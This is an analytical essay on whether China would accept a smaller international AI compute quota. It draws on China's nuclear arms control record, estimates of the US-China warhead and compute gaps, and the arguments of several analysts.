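# China's arms control record and the prospect of a smaller Chinese AI compute quota

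## What it means to freeze a weaker position

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the United States has several times as much of it as China. An international cap on compute could slow AI development or keep it within agreed bounds. Countries would have to divide the total among themselves, and shares based on today's holdings would give China much less than the United States. Would China accept that? And can its conduct on nuclear limits, where it has faced comparable proposals for decades, help predict the answer?

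China has never accepted a negotiated limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. It signed the treaty that bans nuclear tests but never ratified it, and it supports in principle a ban on making the material for warheads but has not declared a halt of its own. Some analysts conclude that China refuses any limit that would hold it in second place, others that it accepts limits on certain terms. McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the US State Department and later led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing would treat any agreement limiting its AI as a form of arms control. If he is right, the nuclear record is the obvious place to look for precedent, though warheads and data centres differ in ways that may matter a good deal.

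### Behind by treaty, or just behind

De facto inferiority means being weaker in practice, with no agreement that forbids catching up. Frozen inferiority means a weaker position made lasting by an agreement that forbids catching up. On the day such an agreement is signed, the gap between the two sides can be the same in both cases.

China lived with de facto inferiority in nuclear weapons for a long time, partly by choice. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency credited it with 150 to 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the "low 200s". *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats these forecasts as a reason to distrust projections. The gap between the forecasts and the later estimate also suggests that China stayed well below what Washington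 thought it could build, even though no treaty limited its warheads.

China then used its freedom to build more warheads, and the Pentagon estimated that its stockpile had reached the low 600s by 2024. If all the nuclear powers had agreed in 2020 to freeze their stockpiles, China would have been no worse off that year, but the freeze would have banned about two thirds of the warheads it has now.

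How much a state gives up in a freeze depends on the no-deal path, which is how people expect the ratio between two rivals to move if they make no agreement. A state that expects to close the gap gives up that chance by signing, while one that expects to fall further behind gives up much less and might even gain. But nobody can observe a no-deal path, and the two sides may disagree about it, or say they do as a bargaining tactic.

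### How a treaty can hold one side down

The bluntest way to freeze a weaker position is to write unequal limits into the treaty, say 3,700 warheads for the United States and 620 for China. Anyone who reads the treaty can then see which party is allowed less.

In its pure form, an equal ceiling does the opposite of freezing a weaker position, because it gives everyone the same maximum. Under a ceiling of 1,000 warheads each, the United States and Russia would have to scrap thousands while China could add 380. But the effect depends heavily on what the ceiling counts. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that in January 2026 the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads, meaning those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and another 1,930 in storage. China had perhaps 34 deployed, though that figure is considerably uncertain, and kept nearly all the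 rest in storage. A ceiling on deployed warheads alone would leave the American reserve untouched, and the United States could put those warheads back on missiles if the treaty broke down.

That overlaps with the form behind most of the argument below, an equal rule with unequal effect. Such a rule is worded identically for all but leaves the side with the larger past effort ahead. It usually works by treating stock, which is what a state already holds, differently from flow, which is what it adds each year. A rule that stops everyone's flow and leaves everyone's stock alone treats the parties alike on paper, but it fixes the existing ratio as firmly as a treaty that spelled the ratio out. It is also easier to defend in public because no clause singles anyone out.

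### The three nuclear limits and the gaps behind them

Three-way nuclear arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China would set limits on the number of warheads or of the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. China's arsenal is a fraction of the size of the other two, so the talks could lock in its weaker position. A freeze at present numbers, or a ratio based on them, would make today's gap legally binding.

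The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which is not yet in force, bans all nuclear explosions. Kristensen and colleagues judge that significantly different warhead designs would probably require new test explosions. The treaty could therefore freeze China's position, since China has far fewer past tests to draw on.

The proposed fissile material cutoff treaty (FMCT) would ban making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It could freeze China's position because China would need new production to build a much larger arsenal. The same authors estimate that its existing material would support roughly 1,000 warheads. The United States and Russia already hold many times more material.

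The table shows the size of the gaps. The figures for warheads and materials come from Kristensen and Korda's chapter in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The count of 45 Chinese tests comes from the reference article *China and weapons of mass destruction*. The last column is calculated from these figures by division.

| | China | United States | Russia | US to China |
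|---|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, January 2026 | 620 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 8 to 1 |
| Warheads in military stockpile, January 2026 | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 6 to 1 |
| Nuclear test explosions, up to 1996 | 45 | about 1,030 | 715 (Soviet Union) | 23 to 1 |
| Plutonium in or available for weapons, start of 2025 (tonnes) | 2.9 | 38.4 | 88 | 13 to 1 |
| Highly enriched uranium in or available for weapons, start of 2025 (tonnes) | 14 | 361 | 672 | 26 to 1 |

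The familiar count of over 5,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia includes retired weapons that have not yet been dismantled, 1,342 of them American. The second row is the fairer comparison for most purposes.

The gap in warheads is the smallest in the table. China is further behind in tests and weapons material, where the proposed limits are worded the same for every country. A test ban or cutoff treaty would therefore look much fairer than a warhead treaty based on today's numbers, but it would preserve a bigger disparity.

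SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists both estimate that China has about 620 warheads in 2026, but Kristensen and Korda wrote for both, so the estimates aren't independent. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, noted slower production than in earlier years, and still projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues can't reproduce a figure above 600 from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Their estimate of 620 therefore includes many warheads for missiles that China is still fielding.

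Of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), only China is significantly expanding its arsenal. Yet if the Pentagon's 2030 projection came true, China would still have several thousand fewer warheads than either the United States or Russia, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Global Risk*. Earlier Pentagon reports projected about 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. The last three reports omit that figure, which is less than half of the current US stockpile. Without a treaty, China would probably still have fewer warheads than either country well into the 2030s.

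The estimates of weapons material are less certain. China has never officially declared that it stopped making plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons, though outside experts believe it stopped in 1987 for uranium and by about 1990 for plutonium. To estimate China's plutonium stock, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *Countries*, starts with the 3.2 tonnes it thinks two reactors produced and subtracts about 360 kilograms for nuclear tests and production losses. The result could be off by 0.6 tonnes either way. The uranium estimate is 14 tonnes, plus or minus 3, and that uncertainty alone puts the American lead in uranium anywhere between 21 to 1 and 33 to 1.

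### Compute, quotas and the size of the AI gap

Analysts measure compute in chips or in total operations, counted in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with decimals. AI chips vary enormously in speed, so a plain count of them is misleading, and analysts usually convert it to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second, at a given level of numerical precision, by the figure for the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100. This measure still ignores other practical factors, such as how quickly the chip can move data in and out of memory.

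A compute quota is the amount or share of capped compute that an agreement would allow a state. It could cover the chips a country has installed, the chips it adds each year, or the operations used to train a single model, and each choice would affect China differently.

The size of a quota based on present holdings depends on the current gap, which published estimates put anywhere from about 3 to 1 to about 50 to 1. Most of this variation comes from people measuring different things.

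Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put the ratio of US to Chinese compute "between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1". They define a country's compute as its stock of AI processors, weighted by how effective each one is. This ratio is the closest available approximation to a count of what each side could use in spring 2026.

McGuire estimates a much wider gap. He writes that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms, a US lead of 50 to 1. His figure measures annual production and, for China, counts only domestically made chips. The two estimates are compatible because Chinese data centres run largely on foreign-made chips.

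*Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected 4.6 million AI chips in China at the end of 2025 and 14.3 million in the United States, hence the ratio of 3 to 1. The foreign part of China's total was about 2.7 million chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, and the other 1.9 million were Huawei's. But the ratio counts weak and strong chips equally and leaves out smuggled chips.

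Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute China had. If the United States leads by 10 to 1 at the median, then by rough arithmetic its lead would be about 12 to 1 at the low end of the smuggling estimate and about 7 to 1 at the high end, with everything else unchanged. Chinese production is almost as uncertain. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000.

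A later estimate, also from Epoch AI, is similar to that of Phillips-Robins and Tan. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter relaying the data secondhand, reports that the United States received about 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent. China received 18 percent of the chips, but these were on average little more than half as powerful as the world average.

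For a negotiator, the choice of measure would matter more than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the two countries split a fixed total in proportion to installed compute, at 10 to 1, China would get about 9 percent. A split by number of chips would give it about 24 percent, and a split by new domestic output about 2 percent. All three are smaller quotas, but Beijing would probably react to them differently.

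It is also unclear how compute would develop without a deal. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Banyan Hill, the American share of new supply was 60 to 63 percent a year in 2022–2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so the gap has been widening. US export policy could reverse this. Rules from January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many Nvidia H200 chips as American customers do, which Phillips-Robins and Tan think could give Chinese firms as many as 2 million chips and a major boost.

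They propose that Washington manage exports to hold the ratio at around 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the American lead fell below 10 to 1. Either policy would resemble a quota because it would aim at a fixed ratio, but the United States would be withholding its own chips, and China would have signed nothing. China could still build as many chips as its factories can manage, so its inferiority would remain de facto, even if Washington maintained it deliberately. Under a compute quota, China would sign an agreement to give up that freedom.

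## The case that China would refuse a smaller quota, or sign and evade it

McGuire thinks China would refuse to sign. He wrote his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, before President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. The essay is about a proposed US-China dialogue on AI safety, but its argument applies to any agreement that would limit China's AI, and it would be especially hard to persuade China to accept a smaller quota.

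### Why McGuire expects a refusal

McGuire argues that Beijing's main worry about AI is falling further behind the United States, and that it worries much less about terrorists getting a dangerous model. He puts China about eight months behind and says it believes it can close the gap. An agreement that constrained its AI would take away that chance, so China would see a frozen compute ratio as a loss.

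China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States. Strategists in China's People's Liberation Army have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. They have also asserted that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If China's leaders believe this, they would see accepting a smaller quota as repeating the Soviet mistake.

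In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire said the Chinese see arms control as something the United States did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War. He gave this as one reason the Biden administration chose to restrict chip exports instead of trying to manage AI jointly with China.

McGuire also thinks China has not had an experience like the one that persuaded American and Soviet leaders to accept arms control. By his account, US-Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 gave both countries' leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe. Nine months later they had signed an agreement on a crisis hotline and a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, since it rests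 on a single case. China also had a nuclear scare in 1969, when border fighting with the Soviet Union raised fears of a Soviet strike, but it was not keen on arms control afterwards.

In 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human, never an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which seems to count against McGuire's view. He calls the agreement sensible but doesn't think it is a template for harder ones, because he can't name another military capability where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

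McGuire's prediction holds only as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal if it breaks the agreement. He thinks tighter export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If Beijing saw a wide and rapidly growing gap, and thought American AI put its security at serious risk, it would probably welcome talks that placed even modest constraints on the United States. China would have little leverage in such talks, but McGuire thinks it would be far more likely to comply with an agreement, because it would expect the United States to detect cheating with its superior models.

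A quota based on present holdings would give China about 9 percent if the gap were 10 to 1, but only 2 percent if it were 50 to 1. Oddly, McGuire's reasoning implies that China would be more likely to accept the 2 percent quota than the 9 percent one, provided it expected to fall even further behind without a deal.

It also means that his forecast depends on what Beijing believes, and his own figures give Beijing some reason for doubt. In the podcast he estimated that Huawei would make at most 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He said Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's and, on Huawei's roadmap, will be 17 times worse in two years. If Chinese planners are still confident, they may be counting on other ways to keep up. McGuire mentions several, including smuggled chips, rented American cloud servers and distillation (training a model on the outputs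 of a stronger one).

Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast, argued that by treating China as the enemy and depriving it of chips, Washington gave up the chance to recruit it into joint control of other AI risks. On a recent trip to China, he had found that academics and company heads were debating how to keep AI aligned with human intentions and were more open to governance than one would expect from McGuire's history. McGuire agreed that the two countries should talk but doubted that Beijing would have worked with Washington in good faith.

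### What the PLA strategists wrote

Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, trace the "struggle" language to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which thirty-five scholars wrote for the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Kulacki (2015), in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, considers the book more candid than China's official white papers because the scholars wrote it to educate Chinese officers, not to persuade foreigners.

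The passages on arms control, which appear in English in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015), support McGuire's main point. They describe arms control as an important means for nuclear states, especially the large ones, to fight for superiority and weaken their opponents. But they also say that it helps prevent nuclear war, saves money on weapons and is compatible with China's own nuclear policy, and that China should take on its proper share of responsibility.

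The authors also use "struggle" for China's own part in arms control, and they advise choosing tactics that protect its security and development. So the word seems to mean a contest that China should enter carefully rather than avoid. Kulacki concludes that the PLA sees progress in arms control as likely, worth supporting and good for China.

The book does advise China to wait. It argues that China's nuclear forces are small and weak, so any limit would affect them more, and that China should not act hastily if the time isn't right or its opponents' motives are unclear. It treats nuclear strength as the basis for bargaining, and recommends that China build up its forces and prepare to join a serious process later. Kulacki finds this paradoxical, but a country that enters talks with 1,000 warheads can expect better terms than one with 250.

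Applied to AI, this advice suggests that China would stall on a quota until its chip industry was much stronger, and then negotiate. China's conduct since 2013 fits the advice. It has built up its arsenal and, according to Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), it announced in March 2026 that it would "strengthen and enlarge" its strategic deterrent. But China would have done the same if it never intended to negotiate. The book is 13 years old, and it records the views of military scholars, which the government may not share.

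There is less evidence for the Soviet lesson. None of the 21 excerpts that the Union of Concerned Scientists translated blames Soviet concessions for the Soviet decline. The one about the Cold War arms race says that the two sides reached a balance of terror and had to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war. Some Chinese scholars draw an encouraging lesson from the period. Wu, a security specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, argues in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that the US-Soviet talks show how regular dialogue and openness about new weapons can prevent miscalculation. Wu wants China to use that history to develop the approach to arms control that best protects its interests.

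Suspicion seems to be more common, though. Hiim and Trøan studied a decade of writing by Chinese strategists and found that many saw American calls for arms control as a trap to lock in US superiority and undermine China's deterrent. Their suspicion hardened during Trump's first term. Hiim and Trøan think China is unlikely to accept a cap on its arsenal in exchange for American reductions unless the cap is very high. If Beijing thinks about compute the same way, it would reject a quota close to what it already has, even if the United States had to give up some of its own.

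### Zhao on deals with a stronger side

Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who used to work in Beijing, gives a similar account of China's motives. In 2020 Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said that the United States knew how to win arms races and could spend its adversary "into oblivion". Zhao (2020), in *View From Beijing*, replied that such threats could not coerce Beijing, which was confident it could outcompete Washington in the long run, and that they would also reinforce an old fear in China that strong states use arms control to extract concessions from weak ones.

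Zhao and McGuire agree that China distrusts deals with a stronger side and expects to do well without them, but they disagree about pressure. McGuire thinks widening the gap with China would eventually make it want limits, while Zhao thinks threatening to do so confirms China's suspicions. Zhao asks why Beijing would help if Washington presents arms control as a tool to compete with it, as McGuire's plan does fairly openly. The best evidence on who is right is how China has behaved when it expected to fall further behind.

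Zhao (2020) also thought that China might change its position, and wrote in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China* that pressure was building on it to take part in arms control among the major powers. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) reported that Chinese officials were saying increasingly clearly that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. In his 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that China had consistently refused to negotiate despite growing American pressure and seemed to have no interest in constraining its capabilities.

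That strongly supports McGuire's view of warhead limits, but it supports his view of AI less well. Zhao attributes part of China's resistance to specific military fears, above all that American missile defences could weaken its ability to retaliate, and a compute quota would raise different fears.

### Dodge and Hochberg on signing and cheating

Unlike McGuire, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China strongly wants international arms control on AI. Their July 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that because China is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They also believe China intends to cheat. They expect American companies to more or less obey the limits because of the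 rule of law, and the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not.

On this view, the size of China's quota would hardly matter. Beijing could accept even a humiliating number, because a split of 9 percent for China and 91 percent for the United States would hold the United States to its share and leave China free to exceed its own.

The historical evidence cited for this view is mostly about other countries, including Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's and Russia's violations of arms control treaties. These cases show that a determined government can break a treaty for years if nobody enforces it, but they can't show what China would do.

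Dodge and Hochberg do offer some evidence about China itself. They say that it has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid enforcement. This is relevant because China did sign those agreements, but Dodge and Hochberg give little detail. They also describe evasion of American chip controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They add that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code for an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing the evidence on chips and espionage, which they then edited.

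China never agreed to American export rules, so evading them is different from breaking a promise. Some of the cloud use may have been legal. McGuire said in the podcast that nothing in US law stops Chinese companies from training models on American cloud servers. The smuggling cases are better evidence that AI chips are hard to track than that China would break an agreement. That difficulty would be a serious problem for any quota, whether or not Beijing planned to cheat.

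Dodge and Hochberg do not cite a Chinese breach of an arms control treaty, or mention US allegations of secret Chinese nuclear tests, which would be more relevant. McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments but doesn't name a case either. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives an example from outside arms control, saying that China complied poorly with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement with the United States. This is better evidence than Versailles because China made that promise itself, to the same partner. CNAS treats the poor compliance as a reason for vigilance and still favours diplomacy.

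The claim that Beijing wants AI arms control is also shaky. Dodge and Hochberg rely on China's July 2025 action plan for global AI governance and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. But they describe both as calls for international cooperation, shared technology and common governance frameworks. China could want all of that, especially the shared technology, and still reject a limit on its chips.

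### Opposite first moves

McGuire argues that China would refuse limits because it is behind, and Dodge and Hochberg argue that it would want them for the same reason. Which is right depends on whether China expects the limits to bind it. A quota that bound both countries would end China's chance to catch up, while one that bound only the United States would make catching up easier.

McGuire thinks China is unlikely to agree to real limits and unlikely to keep them if it did. These views are consistent only if signing has some drawback even for a country that plans to cheat. If Beijing were sure it could cheat safely, it would have little reason to refuse. But it might worry about inspectors in its data centres or American retaliation if it got caught.

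McGuire's argument implies that China would reject a smaller quota or stall, while Dodge and Hochberg's implies that it would quickly accept the number and then fight hard over inspections. None of the three would expect China to accept both the number and intrusive inspections.

The nuclear cases allow a similar test:

| | If China refuses limits that hold it back | If China signs limits in order to evade them |
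|---|---|---|
| Three-way talks | It stays out | It joins and pushes for weak inspections |
| Test ban | It stays out, or signs once it has the tests it needs | It signs and keeps testing in secret |
| Ban on making weapons material | It delays the treaty until it has enough material | It seeks a treaty with weak inspections and keeps producing |

China's refusal to join three-way nuclear talks weakens Dodge and Hochberg's argument. China's arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so if it thought it could cheat, it had good reason to join the talks and slow the other two down. It may have stayed out because inspections would have made cheating difficult, but then good inspections would also deter it from signing a compute quota in bad faith.

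The test ban is harder for McGuire to explain, because China signed it after conducting far fewer tests than the United States. His argument still holds if China already had the warhead designs it needed. The proposed ban on making weapons material is the least informative of the three so far, because China gives up very little by supporting a treaty that doesn't exist.

In the podcast McGuire also pointed out that China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after other countries first signed it. The delay suggests reluctance. But the treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state and sets no limit on its arsenal, so joining did not require China to accept a fixed position behind the United States.

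*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland working paper, attributes past progress to Chinese leaders' belief that the United States and other nuclear powers were moving toward China's ideas about security cooperation, rather than to China catching up with some American capability. It adds that those hopes "have repeatedly been disappointed". This account conflicts with the idea that the PLA strategists' advice guided policy, since that advice should have made China more willing to accept limits as it grew stronger.

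## The case that China accepts limits on certain terms

If China joined past agreements because it thought other nuclear powers were starting to accept its ideas, it may have refused others because of their terms. On this reading, China would accept a limit if the stronger side gave up enough. Chinese officials have said for years what they want, so it's possible to check whether anyone could meet their demands.

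### What Beijing asks for

In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the fullest official statement of China's arms control policy. It was the government's first white paper on arms control since 2005. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry 2025) finds that the government added new subjects, including AI, and kept its long-standing principles.

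China's best-known principle is that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should disarm first. In China's view, the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should make "drastic and substantive" cuts that are verifiable and legally binding. All the nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". A freeze at today's numbers would not meet this principle, because the two largest arsenals wouldn't shrink. Neither would a treaty under which all three countries cut by half, since China would have to start cutting at the same time as the others and the American arsenal would still be six times the size of China's. If the same principle applied to compute, the United States would have to take chips out of use before China accepted any quota.

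Disarmament should also preserve "undiminished security for all", so no step may leave a country less safe. If China agreed to stay at 620 warheads while the United States kept building missile interceptors, China could no longer add missiles to get past them, and its ability to retaliate would shrink. Beijing could therefore insist that a warhead limit cover missile defence as well, or that the ceiling be high enough to make up for it.

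Non-discrimination mostly concerns a rule's wording. It rules out a treaty that allows the United States 3,700 warheads and China 620, but it allows a rule that applies equally to both countries and affects them differently. China itself supports a "nondiscriminatory" ban on making fissile material for weapons, which would leave the American lead in place. A government that insists on both non-discrimination and security can approve of a rule's wording and still object to its effect on security. On AI and other new technologies, the white paper rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by blocs of countries and calls for the United Nations to play the central role. A compute quota that Washington worked out with its allies and then presented to Beijing would be a bloc's rule, made without the United Nations in that role.

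No first use is a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China made it in 1964 and sent the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty on it in 1994. The promise limits how a country uses its weapons, not how many it has, but a country that plans only to retaliate can manage with fewer. China would give up nothing by making this a condition of accepting limits, while the United States would have to change its policy.

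China also wants each country to decide for itself how open to be about its weapons, and the white paper contains no warhead count. Without a starting figure, nobody can verify a freeze or any other limit based on present holdings. China does accept inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By its own account, it had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member. But that convention sets the same limit, zero, for every member, so complying with it doesn't leave China behind the others.

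### Britain and France stay out too

Britain and France, like China, avoid these talks. Moscow has wanted British and French weapons included since its first strategic arms negotiations with Washington. PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, traces that demand from the Cold War to the years after New START and finds that both countries consistently defended the independence of their forces and resisted constraints.

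Mukhatzhanova (2026) writes that neither Britain nor France has signalled any willingness to join soon, although both have fewer warheads than China. Both also plan to expand their arsenals. Britain announced in 2021 that it would raise the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said France would stop publishing the total (Flatoff 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*).

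Britain and France's main reason for staying out of arms control talks is that their arsenals are comparatively small, according to *From declaration to feasibility* by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). China gives the same reason. If staying out of talks proves that a government opposes arms control, then Britain and France oppose it too, which few people would accept.

The parallel was close in 2019, when China and France each had roughly 300 warheads, but it is weaker now. China has more than twice as many warheads as Britain's new ceiling allows, and ECFR expects the Chinese force to far surpass both European arsenals even after their increases. Unlike China, Britain and France have also ratified the test ban and declared that they no longer make fissile material for weapons.

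The comparison with Britain and France also counts against the view that China would join on the right terms. US and Russian arsenals have shrunk enormously since the Cold War, yet Britain and France still stay out of arms control talks. Perhaps countries with small arsenals don't join such talks, whatever the larger ones do.

### What scholars think would bring China in

The most detailed plan comes from Li Bin, who directed the arms control programme at Tsinghua University. His paper *China's Potential to Contribute to Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament*, written soon after the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, proposed that China make commitments in stages as those two countries cut from thousands of warheads to hundreds. China would first support talks on a fissile material treaty, then declare a halt to its own production, join the treaty once it existed and reveal how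 much material it held. It would join in cutting warheads only at the end. It would also promise to keep its weapons off alert and its warheads stored apart from missiles, as it already did.

Li attributed China's reluctance mainly to inexperience in disarmament diplomacy rather than to deliberate calculation. He also saw American missile defence as an obstacle, because China couldn't tell how many weapons it would need to overcome it. His plan assumed that China wanted a small force and could easily promise to keep one. That assumption is harder to defend now that China's build-up includes 320 missile silos (Wu, 2025, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*).

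In *China is Willing to Negotiate on Nuclear Arms* (Defense One, 2020), Kulacki names two prerequisites for talks. They would have to run through the United Nations, because Chinese leaders see deals among a few powerful countries as a form of domination. The United States would also have to accept mutual vulnerability, which means admitting that it can't stop China from retaliating with at least some nuclear weapons. Kulacki recommends that Washington also pledge no first use and discuss limits on missile defence, but he thinks China would negotiate without either. He says China has never made a no-first-use pledge a precondition for talks, so Beijing may be willing to drop that demand, which is one of the main ones in the white paper.

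Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua, proposed more demanding terms (Wu 2019). He wrote that three-way talks should begin with mutual vulnerability and cover missiles and missile defences together. He wanted a joint no-first-use statement and further American and Russian cuts to every type of warhead, including those in storage. He also wanted new methods of inspection and counting. China protects its missiles by hiding and moving them, so the on-site inspections that Washington and Moscow use would undermine its deterrent. It also keeps most of its warheads in storage, so New START's rules would have counted almost none of them. Even on these terms, Wu thought a formal three-way treaty extremely unlikely.

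By 2025 he was no more hopeful about numerical limits. He wrote that most observers consider limits on capabilities unrealistic while China's forces are so much smaller than those of the other two. He wants Chinese strategists to stop seeing arms control mainly as a way to restrain China. He thinks American restraint would help with this, but public shaming would not.

Arbatov, Santoro and Zhao (2020), a Russian, an American and a Chinese scholar, each found reasons for their own country to want three-way arms control. But Zhao's proposals that year start from the view that trading warheads for warheads won't work. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (2020), he writes that Beijing could accept parity but Washington could not. He is pessimistic about proportional cuts and about a Chinese freeze in return for American reductions. Modest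 cuts in American warheads would do little to ease China's fears about missile defence.

He suggests other trades. In one, the United States could invite China to a joint study of whether American defences could stop North Korean missiles without stopping Chinese ones, and China could say more about the size of its arsenal. In another, Washington could be more open about its military space programmes, and China could declare a halt to making fissile material.

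The most ambitious trade is a single ceiling on heavy bombers, submarine missile launchers and launchers for land-based missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, whether the weapons are nuclear or conventional. China leads in medium- and intermediate-range land missiles and the United States in long-range forces, and their totals were about equal in 2020. China would get parity without the United States having to scrap thousands of warheads. Zhao adds that Chinese leaders could not risk appearing to have entered talks under American pressure.

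Zhao and Kulacki both think China has bigger worries than the gap in warhead numbers. Kulacki says China is "not overly concerned" about the gap and fears a precise conventional attack on its missiles much more. If they are right, the large US and Russian cuts that Beijing officially demands would not address its main worry, and China would still have reasons to stay out of arms control.

### A price or a polite refusal

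A condition may be one that the other side could meet, or it may be a polite refusal. Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* describes the "special and primary" formula as a refusal that Beijing has relied on to avoid serious discussions. In July 2020 Fu Cong, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said China would join talks "the next day" if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level. But he added, according to BusinessMirror's *China calls U.S. invite to nuclear arms talks a ploy* (2020), that "we know that that's not going to happen".

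A genuine condition for accepting limits should not change as other countries come closer to meeting it. In 1982 China asked the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their arsenals, and both countries have since cut theirs by more than 80 percent. Chinese officials now ask for "drastic" cuts without giving a figure. The phrase about special responsibility, however, has hardly changed since at least 2008, when it appeared in a defence white paper that Li quotes.

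Beijing could reasonably reply that it may now need deeper American cuts to be as safe as before, because in 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had strictly limited missile defence. But that doesn't explain why China stayed out of warhead talks around 2000, when the treaty was still in force and the American and Russian arsenals had already fallen by more than half.

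China's own growth has also narrowed the American lead, from 13 to 1 in 2019, by Wu's figures, to 6 to 1 now. In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador still said that it would not take part "at this stage", RTÉ reported. If the gap were the real obstacle, Beijing might have softened a little by then.

Clarke (2025) offers another explanation, that China may consider talks only after it reaches at least parity. Parity would then be a real condition, but China would meet it by building more warheads. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Carnegie Endowment (2019) reports that in 2019 a Beijing insider suggested China offer not to build up to 600 warheads if the United States and Russia came down to 600. The author replied that neither country would seriously consider it, and China has since passed 600.

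It also matters whether a government puts its conditions into a draft treaty that others could sign. China has done so on no first use and, with Russia, on weapons in space. The white paper mentions both drafts, but it contains no draft treaty on warhead numbers and no figure or date at which China would join one. China seems most willing to draft treaties that would require it to give up little.

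At least one of China's conditions was genuine, though. Countries negotiated the test ban in a United Nations setting, as Kulacki says China requires, and China helped write the treaty and signed it. Other conditions haven't been properly tested. The United States has not accepted mutual vulnerability, and Wu thinks it is moving away from doing so, with plans for more deployed warheads and the "Golden Dome" missile defence system. China's continued absence from talks therefore doesn't show that it would stay away if the United States met those conditions.

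The clearest test would be an offer that gave China immediate formal equality. Zhao's launcher ceiling and an idea that ECFR takes from the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis would both do that. Under Lewis's idea, all three countries would voluntarily keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loads every launcher it has, so it would have room to grow and wouldn't need to wait for American warhead cuts. If Beijing turned down such an offer, it would be hard to believe that its objection is to the terms.

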